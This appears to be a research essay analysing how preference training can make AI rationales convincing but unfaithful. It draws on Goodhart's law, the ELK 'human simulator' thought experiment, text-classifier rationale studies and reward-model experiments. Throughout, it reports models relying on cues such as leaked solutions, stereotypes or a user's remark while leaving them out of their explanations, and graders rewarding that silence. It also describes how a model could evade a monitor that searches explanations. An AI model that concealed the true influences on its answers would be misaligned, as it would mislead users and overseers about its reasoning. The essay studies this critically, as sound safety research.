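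A developer could try to reverse the preference by giving a point to any rationale that mentions a cue. With a β of 0.5, the model that disclosed the student's remark 30 per cent of the time would then do so 76 per cent of the time. But false admissions would rise too, because the grader can't distinguish them from true ones. If the model wrongly cited the cue as an influence on 5 per cent of the answers it didn't affect, training would raise that to 28 per cent. With a β of 0.25, the two figures after training would be 96 and 74 per cent. If the cue affected half of all answers, the share of admissions that were true would then fall from 86 per cent before training to 56 per cent after it.

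### The answer has to survive the omission

This premise always holds for a post-hoc explanation, which comes too late to change the answer, but it can easily be false for a reasoning trace. In a long calculation, for example, a model might take a number from a leaked solution and carry it through six conversions. If it doesn't write the number down, it may lose track.

If leaving out the number lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.3, and a correct answer is worth 5 points, then omitting it still gains 1 point for looking better but loses 1.5 points on average for accuracy. Disclosure is now half a point ahead, and with a β of 0.5 the rate of disclosure rises from 30 to about 54 per cent, even though the grader's taste has not changed.

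This calculation applies the formula to the average reward for each style, but the formula applies to individual responses. Using averages makes sense only if the model cannot influence which of its responses are correct. Suppose that disclosing responses are right 80 per cent of the time and silent ones 50 per cent, and that training can also pick out the silent responses that happen to be right. Those score 6 points, more than any other kind, and disclosure falls to about 8.5 per cent with the same β. A model can approach this on questions that recur in training, where it can learn which silent route leads to the right answer. On new questions, the average is the better guide. The working-memory defence therefore holds, but it weakens as a model gets better at reaching answers without the written step.

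This protection also covers only the text a model uses to reach its answer. A model that has to write down a number to finish a calculation can still leave out the sentence "I took this from the leaked solution". In Ferreira and colleagues' maths task, before they trained the model further, access to the forbidden solutions raised accuracy by 18 points and acknowledgments by less than 2.

The premise could also fail in a better way, if the model can't write a decent chemical argument for C. If only B has a good argument, a grader who rewards good arguments moves the model's answer back to B, and the model reaches B through the chemistry it writes down. Training meant to make the rationale convincing then removes the influence instead of concealing it. Most people who reward clear reasoning hope for this result, and they may well get it on problems where bad answers are hard to defend.

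### Training has to push hard enough

The formula multiplies old probabilities, so training cannot introduce a rationale that the starting model never writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the starting model already supports. Rare rationales also spread slowly. If only one rationale in a thousand omits the remark, a β of 0.25 raises that share to about 5 per cent. The penalty on drift is meant to limit how far the model moves from its starting behaviour.

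The penalty offers limited protection here because the model already omits the remark 70 per cent of the time. Training it to omit the remark every time takes a drift of only −log 0.7, or about 0.36 *nats* (the unit of drift when using natural logarithms). For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 responses can take a model about 6 nats from its starting point. As Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little drift.

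Their experiments are the best-known measurements of what happens when training pursues a proxy too far. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its scores *gold*. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the drift, and a and b for constants fitted to each method, the gold score followed

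- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N selection
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proposed its best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to N = 60,000. When the reinforcement learning included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty did no more than stopping early would have. The paper cautions that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

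Reassuringly, they found that more comparison data made the proxies harder to exploit, and that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. But their gold score measures the general quality of a response, not the faithfulness of its rationale, so the results apply to faithfulness only by analogy. The analogy is also too optimistic in one respect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. General quality entered that regime only after a period of improvement. On the student's question, faithfulness enters it at the first step, because every point gained through silence makes the rationales less faithful. Stopping early can therefore only limit the damage. Developers also can't look for a peak in faithfulness, because they aren't measuring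 it.

Direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted such methods. Smaller models, and models with a tighter drift budget, relied more on simple features such as length. Whether a rationale mentions the student's remark is also a rather simple feature, so a tight budget may not stop a model from learning to leave it out.

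Drift can also accumulate, because developers sometimes train a model, make the result the new reference, and train again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every round reaches its optimum, k rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by k. Four cautious rounds with a β of 1 would therefore take disclosure from 30 per cent to 13.6, 5.5, 2.1 and finally 0.8 per cent. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score but not for the true reward, which was considerably higher with reference resets than with a low β. The formula ignores the path that training takes, which evidently affects the result.

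### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can go wrong under Goodhart's law, and each can affect rationales.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the proxy. Suppose a bank has a model write 16 explanations for refusing a mortgage and sends the customer the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the score equals faithfulness plus random error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. An explanation that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point more faithful than average, because selecting for a high score also selects for positive error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can adjust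 for it. The bank's customer also still gets a more faithful explanation, on average, than one picked at random.

That comfort depends on how common very large errors are. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors do little harm, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores go with *lower* values of the goal. For the bank, this would mean that rationales containing some phrase the reward model greatly overrates are selected nearly every time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that modest random error could not have made their gold score fall, so the cause must have been either these very large errors or another of the four mechanisms.

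*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Perhaps, among explanations of up to ten sentences, longer ones report more of what influenced the decision, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Training then produces sixty sentences about a decision that depended on two facts. The labelled data would not have revealed the problem, because it contained no explanations that long. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change comes suddenly as optimisation gets stronger. Pan and colleagues attribute a reward model's biases towards length and unfaithful reasoning to the same tension between optimising a proxy and reasoning well.

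In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy directly and breaks its connection to the goal. Developers might notice that traces containing "wait, let me check that" usually contain a real check and more often end in a correct answer. If they then reward the phrase, the model soon learns to write it even when it checks nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises students' marks, which doesn't improve their learning and makes the marks a worse measure of it.

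*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. For example, a company might sell software that screens job applicants, knowing that a regulator will search the explanations for references to sex or age. The company trains the model until those references disappear, but leaves its decisions unchanged. The regulator's measure would have worked reasonably well if nobody had known about it. A model with its own aim and some idea of what its monitor looks for could evade the monitor in the same way, but adversarial Goodhart can happen without such a model.

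Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. Training on the student's question most resembles the rewarded "wait", in that the text changes to suit the grader but the process it is supposed to describe does not change.

### The human simulator

The argument so far depends on silence scoring higher than disclosure. A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) suggests that the argument might also hold if the two score the same.

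Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People watch the forecast video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe. But some actions would let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and take the diamond, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must somehow represent the screen to forecast the video correctly. So the developers train a second part, the *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal state, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

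Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. That training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's state and puts them into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training cannot tell them apart. But when the thief puts up a screen good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better.

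For rationales, the corresponding question is "Why did you answer C?" A direct translator would report what in the network led to C. A human simulator would use the question and answer to write a reason that a reader would believe. When chemical reasoning produced the answer, both give the same chemical explanation and get the same score. Training on such cases therefore doesn't penalize the human simulator, even though its rationale for the student's question leaves out the remark.

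Christiano and colleagues worked by playing two roles, a builder who proposes a training method and a breaker who looks for a case in which it fails. Several of their rounds carry over to rationales:

- **Let someone who knows the truth write the labels.** A person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then records what really happened. A human simulator that copies ordinary viewers now gets caught. But a reporter that looks for every trick a person could think of would pass, and would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands. Labels based on planted cues have the same weakness.
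- **Penalise complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only something like a dictionary. For a large enough predictor with unfamiliar enough concepts, however, the dictionary could be the bigger of the two.
- **Compare answers across cases.** A reporter that describes tampering in one scene and denies it in an almost identical one, where the tampering is merely harder to see, looks suspicious. The breaker's answer is a reporter that also keeps its stories consistent with one another.

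The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more closely on the predictor's state. A bad reporter could satisfy this by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Similarly, a model asked for a rationale could give a different plausible reason each time without ever giving the real one.

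None of this shows that actual training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, so they reject a method if they can imagine one way it would fail, however improbable. They write that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would produce, and they think it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly. If a model already represents why it answered C, reporting that reason might be easier than working out what a reader would believe.

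That last hope is weaker for rationales than for diamonds. The predictor has to represent the thief's screen, or its forecast of the video would be wrong. But a student's remark can lead a model to answer C without the model representing that the remark was the reason. If the network contains no record of the influence, a direct translator has nothing to translate, and even a model trained with perfect labels would first have to learn something about itself that it never needed for answering questions.

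## Early evidence from text classifiers trained on human rationales

In the earliest experiments on convincing and faithful explanations, between 2017 and 2024, several groups used text classifiers, small models that give a text a label such as "positive" or "negative". The explanations were highlighted words in the text. Chatbots that explain themselves in sentences have since made most of this work outdated, but it is still useful because a researcher can delete a highlighted word and see whether the label changes.

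*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) is a position paper that set out the worry without experiments. It distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. Suppose a 40-level decision tree imitates a model well, and a developer cuts it to ten levels because nobody can follow forty. The shorter tree is persuasive in Herman's sense, and it may be the better one to show people.

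Herman worried that researchers would lose track of how much faithfulness they had given up. People trust explanations that match their expectations, so when those expectations are wrong, human ratings can favour an explanation that shares the error. Publication would amplify the effect, because journals publish the methods with the best ratings and other researchers copy them. This process favours such explanations even if nobody trains a model on the ratings. Herman suggested producing the most faithful explanation first and adapting it to readers in a separate step.

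*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) went further and called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People explain themselves for several reasons, including to teach and to justify what they did. A user who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right. Training for plausibility rewards persuasion instead. The conflict is worst when the model is wrong, because giving a merely convincing explanation is then closer to lying than to revealing an innocent mistake, as a faithful explanation would.

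Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) disagree in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They cite Zhou and colleagues' view that, of two equally correct explanation methods, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable because people understand it better. This is hard to dispute when both methods are equally faithful, but training for plausibility does nothing to ensure that they are.

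### Scoring a highlight

In *rationale extraction*, a classifier labels a text and an *extractor* marks the words that supposedly led to the label. The extractor scores each word's importance and highlights the top few per cent. Some extractors use a fixed formula, such as a gradient method, which scores each word by how sensitive the label's probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. Others are networks that learn from human highlights, which mark the words people thought justified the correct label. Researchers usually measure plausibility as agreement with these human highlights, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

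Two standard measures of faithfulness compare probabilities. If p is the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label, then

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent sure that "The plot drags but the acting is superb" is positive. Removing "superb" lowers its confidence to 30 per cent, and this drop of 0.60 is the highlight's comprehensiveness. Keeping only "superb" lowers its confidence to 85 per cent, and this drop of 0.05 is the highlight's sufficiency. If the classifier is 88 per cent sure without "acting" and 55 per cent sure with "acting" alone, that highlight has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.35. "Superb" is the more faithful highlight because high comprehensiveness is better and so, despite its name, is low sufficiency. Published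 scores usually average over highlights of several lengths, from 1 to 50 per cent of the words.

### Training highlights to match people's

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained classifiers and extractors with penalties for wrong labels, low comprehensiveness, poor sufficiency and disagreement with human highlights. The penalty for wrong labels had a weight of 1, and they tried weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 for each of the others. They could also switch penalties off, which allows a comparison between highlights from a gradient method, from an extractor trained only to match people, and from one trained with all the penalties:

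| Dataset and task | Gradient method's agreement with people | Comprehensiveness: gradient method | Comprehensiveness: human highlights only | Comprehensiveness: all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.8 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.335 |
| SST (sentiment of short film reviews) | 58.9 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 37.3 | 0.331 | 0.180 | 0.293 |
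| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 22.3 | 0.222 | 0.127 | 0.135 |
| Movies (sentiment of long film reviews) | 13.3 | 0.184 | 0.024 | 0.283 |

The clearest case is the Movies dataset. The extractor trained only on human highlights scored 94.3 for agreement with people, yet deleting the words it marked lowered the classifier's confidence by just 2.4 percentage points on average. Deleting the gradient method's highlights lowered confidence several times more, so the small drop is probably not only due to long reviews repeating their verdict.

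On e-SNLI and SST, by contrast, matching people's rationales did not lower comprehensiveness. Sufficiency shows the same split between datasets. The gradient method had also agreed best with people on e-SNLI and SST, which suggests that the classifier was already relying on much the same words as they were. The agreement scores are only a rough guide, because they also depend on how many words people marked.

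The classifier and the extractor were separate networks, and without the faithfulness penalties nothing connected them. The extractor learned to predict which words people would mark without access to the classifier, much like the human simulator that reports what a viewer would conclude. Its highlights were faithful only where the classifier happened to use the words that people mark. These results therefore do not show that training made an initially faithful explanation less faithful.

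Adding the faithfulness penalties lowered agreement with people by less than one point on any dataset and task performance by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The penalties raised comprehensiveness on every dataset, though only slightly on MultiRC, and the result on Movies varied widely across three training runs. However, the training signal can't pass through the extractor's choice of top words. When the extractor and classifier were separate networks, the penalties therefore didn't change the highlights, but the classifier learned to depend on whatever words the extractor marked.

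A classifier can learn to depend on unsuitable words. In a side experiment on SST, Chan and colleagues inverted the human highlights and trained a classifier to rely on the words people had left unmarked. Comprehensiveness was 0.242, compared with 0.232 for the original highlights, and accuracy was nearly the same. Sufficiency was clearly worse, at 0.357 compared with 0.249.

Chan and colleagues also combined faithfulness, plausibility and task performance into a single score between 0 and 1, giving each equal weight. On Movies, the model trained only to match people scored 0.667, higher than every earlier method in the comparison, although its faithfulness component was 0.024. A researcher who chose methods by that score would have favoured convincing highlights over faithful ones. Herman had warned about this kind of selection five years earlier.

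Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, found a way to train the extractor on faithfulness too. Their method estimates how the penalties would change if the extractor marked different words. Compared with training on labels alone, joint training on e-SNLI raised comprehensiveness from 0.243 to 0.329, improved sufficiency from 0.205 to 0.059 (lower is better), and raised agreement with people from 21 to 87, while accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent. One item pairs a man pushing a cart with a woman smoking a cigarette. The trained model marks those words as its reasons for answering "contradiction", and they are good reasons that a classifier can use.

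The results on CoS-E were less happy. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for faithfulness and for plausibility, and reported a slight inverse correlation between the two properties. Their test scores suggest that "slight" is too mild:

| Dataset | Penalties | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Faithfulness only | 0.305 | 0.000 | 59.6 |
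| e-SNLI | Faithfulness and plausibility | 0.309 | 0.040 | 87.1 |
| CoS-E | Faithfulness only | 0.280 | 0.000 | 66.9 |
| CoS-E | Faithfulness and plausibility | 0.121 | 0.149 | 73.9 |

On CoS-E, agreement rose by seven points, but comprehensiveness fell by more than half. One possible reason is that common-sense questions depend on knowledge that isn't in the question, so the words people mark may not be enough for a small classifier.

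### When the cost falls on accuracy

Resck and colleagues used a fixed explanation method, LIME, which deletes words at random and uses the effects to estimate how much each word matters. They didn't train LIME to match human rationales, so its highlights could become more like those rationales only if the classifier's behaviour changed. They therefore think Jacovi and Goldberg's objection doesn't apply to their approach, which is a reasonable argument.

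Their training objective gave a weight w to ordinary classification and 1 − w to a second task, which taught the classifier to respond more to human-marked words than to randomly chosen ones. They trained models with different values of w and picked a good compromise for each of three classifiers on three datasets. On hate-speech posts, the agreement with people of DistilBERT, a small language model, rose by 1.1 points at w = 0.20, while its accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 84.8 per cent. A simpler classifier based on word counts gained 7.0 points of agreement at w = 0.002 but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. On film reviews and tweets, agreement rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points, and accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points, usually for the better.

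Faithfulness held up fairly well. Sufficiency improved in seven of the nine cases, while comprehensiveness fell in six, by at most 0.10. Sufficiency may have improved partly because training a classifier on highlighted words alone should make it more confident when given only those words. Resck and colleagues also picked their compromises by eye from plots of the test results, which probably makes the figures slightly too favorable.

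### What FRESH makes faithful by construction

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to design a model whose rationales would be faithful. Their system, FRESH, has three parts. A support model learns the task from whole texts, and its gradients or attention weights are used to score each word's importance. An extractor uses these scores to select a short snippet from each text. A new classifier then learns the task from the snippets alone, and sees only a snippet when it labels a new text.

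The design guarantees that the final classifier received no words from outside the snippet, however complicated the classifier is. It doesn't show why the extractor chose those words or how the classifier used them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the importance scores need not be faithful to the support model.

To show how an explanation can omit the word that decided the label, Jacovi and Goldberg invented this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the extractor has learned to copy human highlights, and the system judges the review negative because of "Iran" but would judge it positive if the word were "Hawaii". People rarely cite a country's name as grounds for a bad review, so the extractor does best by reacting to "Iran" and passing on only "disappointed", from which the classifier predicts "negative". The explanation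 accurately shows the only word the classifier received, but it leaves out "Iran".

A snippet can also carry information in ways no reader would suspect, such as through its position in the text. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by predicting a system's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For FRESH, their predictions were right 35 per cent of the time on news articles with four possible topics, where guessing gives 25 per cent, but only 52 per cent of the time on film sentiment with two possible labels, where guessing gives 50 per cent. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the design doesn't rule out the classifier using the pattern of positions, not that the classifier used it.

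A user study by Chan and colleagues shows how such systems can mislead people. Five annotators looked at highlights for 50 film reviews and guessed whether the model had called each review positive or negative. One model was A2R, another system whose classifier works from selected words, which the researchers had retrained to match human highlights. The annotators guessed its answers correctly only 41 per cent of the time. Its highlights supported the correct label, but the model had often chosen the other one. The annotators were still slightly more confident with A2R than with any other trained method, although the study was small and they agreed poorly with one another.

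Restricting the classifier to human-like snippets can also lower its performance. When Chan and colleagues trained their variant of FRESH to match human highlights, its performance score (F1, out of 100) fell from 94.0 to 74.8 on Movies and from 64.5 to 38.4 on MultiRC, but barely changed on SST or e-SNLI. The large drops were on the two datasets where the gradient method's highlights had agreed least with people's. When people's reasons don't suit the model, it seems that a system must either lose accuracy or use something its explanation leaves out.

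Jacovi and Goldberg preferred to let the classifier decide from the whole text, then search for words that lead it to the same label. The highlighted words are evidence for a decision the classifier has already made, and are not meant to be all of the evidence.

### From highlighted words to written reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about incentives applies whether a model explains its answers by highlighting words or by writing sentences, because persuasion is the wrong training objective in both cases. The experiments with unconnected networks also support the general point that training explanations to resemble those people would give does not make them depend on the computation behind the answer.

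The numbers carry over much less well to written reasons. Comprehensiveness works for highlights because a researcher can delete the highlighted part of the input. A written reason often refers to background knowledge, such as a fact of chemistry, which can't be deleted from the prompt. Written reasons can also be unfaithful in more ways than highlights, because they can deny that "Iran" made any difference as well as leave it out.

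The training also differs. The extractors in *UNIREX* and *REFER* learned to copy a fixed set of human highlights, whereas preference training rewards whatever rationales its grader scores highest, including ones that no person wrote. Written rationales are therefore probably at greater risk of becoming unfaithful. However, a reasoning trace has a connection to the answer that the separate extractors' highlights lacked.

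CoS-E and e-SNLI both include explanations that people wrote in full sentences, but these experiments used only the highlights. No grader chose between rival explanations, so the experiments cannot show whether a reward model would score the explanation that leaves out "Iran" higher.

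## How reward models score disclosed and undisclosed reasons

Researchers can test a grader's preferences directly by giving it two rationales for the same answer, one that discloses a cue and one that doesn't, and comparing the scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, expects the undisclosed reason to score higher, because a model that optimises a score has an incentive to fabricate rationales. Like the four premises, this argument rests on incentives and needs to be tested with measurements. Two groups published such measurements in 2025, and one of them also trained models on a reward model's verdicts.

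### Two rationales for the same answer

In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran the cue test on three reasoning models and on ordinary chat models from the same developers. They used seven cues on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Their judge model counted a cue as acknowledged only if the trace described the cue's influence, not if it merely repeated the cue.

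| Cue (acknowledgment rate among switched answers, %) | DeepSeek-R1 / ordinary DeepSeek | Gemini reasoning / ordinary | Qwen reasoning / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59 / 7 | 68 / 13 | 47 / 5 |
| Black squares beside the answers in worked examples | 25 / 1 | 35 / 1 | 17 / 1 |
| White squares, used the same way | 22 / 2 | 32 / 0 | 14 / 1 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 16 / 1 |
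| A worked example with the wrong label | 25 / 0 | 49 / 2 | 14 / 0 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The reasoning models did much better on most cues. The exception most relevant to the chemistry student is the last row, where the pressure comes from the user and hardly any model of either kind wrote that the user's doubt had changed its answer.

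Chua and Evans suspected that reward models explain part of the difference. Preference training scores an ordinary chat model's whole response, including the rationale, while most of DeepSeek-R1's reward depended on final answers. A reward model scoring "the professor chose C, so I'll go with C" has no way to check whether the professor's choice really changed the answer, and may score the admission as invented. That would be an understandable mistake, because when Gemini's reasoning model attributed a change in its answer to the professor, it was right only 24 per cent of the time. People may also prefer a clean argument to one that wavers.

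To test this, the researchers sampled each reasoning model ten more times on the switched questions, looking for two responses with the same answer, only one of which disclosed the cue. They had no access to the developers' reward models, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each response separately from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for following the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that didn't disclose the cue won 63 per cent of comparisons for the Gemini model and 71 per cent for the Qwen model, with DeepSeek-R1 in between. A program that checks final answers would have given both responses the same reward.

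The exact percentages are doubtful. The win rates for individual cues range from 65 to 86 per cent for Gemini and from 84 to 100 per cent for Qwen. An average can't be lower than every number in it, so Chua and Evans must have counted something differently in the overall and per-cue figures, perhaps draws. The samples were also small, with margins of error as wide as 39 points. But the undisclosed version won more often in every comparison they could make.

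Two of the four cues in this test came with a warning, such as not to be biased by the argument. Disclosing the use of one of these cues revealed a broken instruction, so a grader that scores instruction-following should mark the response down. The professor and black-squares cues came with no warning, yet the version that didn't disclose the cue still scored higher between 74 and 95 per cent of the time.

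This is only indirect evidence about training, because GPT-4o was a stand-in. No developer is known to have trained these models on ratings from that prompt, and GPT-4o was asked about instructions and might have rated the explanations differently if asked about honesty. The paired responses also differed in more than disclosure. In a typical disclosing response, the model says that (A) fits best and then answers (B) because the professor did. That contradiction, rather than the disclosure, might have lowered the score. Training would discourage disclosure in either case, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

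The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models does not isolate the effect of the reward either. DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart share a base model, but R1's responses to the professor cue were about twice as long, and R1 had some training on reward models too. The Qwen models differ in size, at 32 and 72 billion parameters. Copying R1's way of writing was also enough to produce most of the difference in disclosure. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning, disclosed the professor cue 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for the ordinary Llama.

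### What a trained reward model scores lower

Ferreira and colleagues used real reward models on their two tasks with forbidden cues. In the maths task, Math Book, the prompt lists three algebra problems and gives the solutions to two of them, one of which is the problem the model has to solve. The counterfactual version of the prompt replaces that problem's solution with the solution to an unrelated problem.

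In one problem, Roy has five tablets and takes one every 15 minutes. Without the solution, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 multiplied five by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution in the prompt, it correctly wrote that Roy takes the first tablet at minute 0 and the fifth at minute 60. It did not mention the solution, so a reader would think the model had worked this out by itself.

The counterfactual version of BiasQA, the pronoun task, replaces the profession with a neutral term, so "the file clerk" becomes "the person". The task has no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often the model chose the stereotypical pronoun.

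Before any training, the researchers measured how disclosure affects a response's score. They had a larger Llama model write three responses to each of 200 maths problems: one with a wrong answer, one with the right answer and no mention of the solution, and one with the right answer and an admission of having used the solution. Skywork-Reward-Gemma, a publicly available reward model with 27 billion parameters, then scored them. When the prompt banned using the solution, right answers scored lower with the admission than without it, though still higher than wrong answers. When the researchers removed the ban, right answers scored high with or without the admission.

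So the ban created the conflict. The reward model reasonably penalized responses that disclosed a rule violation. Its mistake was in scoring the other responses, which may have broken the same rule without showing it. In the student's question, nobody has forbidden the model to consider the remark, so this result suggests that disclosing it might lower the score little or not at all. GPT-4o's ratings suggest otherwise, because it gave lower ratings to admissions about the professor even though there was no ban. Employers, banks and hospitals do forbid certain reasons, so the same conflict can arise in practice.

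### Choosing the best of 16

The reward models then chose among responses from the 8-billion-parameter model. With Skywork-Reward-Gemma as the grader, the results were as follows:

| Measure (% of all test questions) | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: right answers, solution in the prompt | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Math Book: right answers, solution removed | 56.4 | 78.6 |
| Math Book: solution acknowledged | 2.7 | 1.7 |
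| BiasQA: stereotypical answers, profession in the prompt | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers, profession removed | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| BiasQA: stereotype acknowledged | 23.3 | 30.3 |

Ferreira and colleagues read the maths figures as showing a growing potential for deception, since accuracy rises by 18 points while acknowledgment falls. But accuracy rose by 22 points when there was no solution to copy, so most of the improvement could come from picking better responses. The advantage of having the solution shrank under selection, from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The fall in acknowledgment is also tiny, from about seven responses to about four across 254 test problems.

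There are two reasons not to dismiss the maths result entirely. First, accuracy cannot go much above 93.6 per cent, which limits how wide the gap can get, but selection still removed about three-quarters of the errors when the solution was present and only half when it was absent. Second, the gap did widen for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 11.8 to 17.5 points, while acknowledgment fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per cent.

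BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection increases reliance on the cue. Selection raised the stereotype rate by almost 16 points when the sentence named a profession but hardly affected the pronouns when it said "person", so the gap between the two versions grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgment also rose, by 7 points. The reward model favoured stereotypical answers, some of which included an admission, and it evidently did not penalise admissions enough to make them rarer. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward model, acknowledgment fell from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent.

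The acknowledgment figures are also less reliable for BiasQA than for the maths task. Ferreira and colleagues compared their judge model's labels with their own on 100 responses for each task. The labels matched on 95 per cent of the maths responses but only 79 per cent of the pronoun responses, where the judge tended to find stereotypes that were not stated in the rationale.

They also counted individual unfaithful explanations, in which the model gives the cued answer without acknowledging the cue and gives a different answer once the cue is removed. This count rose steadily on both tasks as the reward model had more responses to choose from. For best-of-N selection, though, the response without the cue was sampled at random rather than chosen by the reward model. A reward model that only finds right answers would therefore raise the count, because there would be more right answers to compare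 with the same random samples, even if the model relied on the cue no more than before.

### Training on the reward model's choices

Preference training avoids that flaw, because the same trained model answers both versions of the prompt. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation, using pairs ranked by either the 8-billion-parameter or the 27-billion-parameter reward model, and measured two gaps. When the cue is in the prompt, the *reliance gap* is how much accuracy, or the stereotype rate, rises, and the *acknowledgment gap* is how much acknowledgment rises. If rationales disclosed every use of the cue, and the judge caught every disclosure, the two gaps should grow together.

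| Task and way of drawing answers | Reliance gap: before / small reward model / large | Acknowledgment gap: before / small reward model / large |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book, most probable text | 18.1 / 22.8 / 23.9 | 1.6 / 3.7 / 4.3 |
| Math Book, majority of 16 samples | 26.4 / 33.6 / 33.3 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| BiasQA, most probable text | 4.8 / 7.9 / 17.6 | 12.1 / 11.2 / 16.7 |
| BiasQA, majority of 16 samples | 10.5 / 8.0 / 20.9 | 2.6 / 0.6 / 7.2 |

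In seven of the eight comparisons, the reliance gap grew and the acknowledgment gap grew by less or shrank. The exception is BiasQA with the small reward model and majority voting, where reliance fell. The 3-billion-parameter model also showed this pattern in seven of eight comparisons. On Math Book with majority voting, its reliance gap grew from 17.8 to over 39 points, while its acknowledgment gap stayed at zero.

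Seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each trained model is counted twice, once for each way of drawing answers. Each size of Llama has only four combinations of task and reward model. The direction is still fairly consistent, and each figure averages three training runs.

In the worked example about the student, the model keeps its answer and learns to drop the disclosure. In the first row of the table, by contrast, the model used the solution more often after training and still seldom disclosed it. The acknowledgment gap was about 9 per cent of the reliance gap before training and 18 per cent after training with the large reward model, so by that measure the model did not become less likely to disclose each use. Either change would mislead readers of the rationales more often, but these results better support the claim that preference training increases undisclosed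 reliance than the claim that it teaches a model to hide what it used to disclose.

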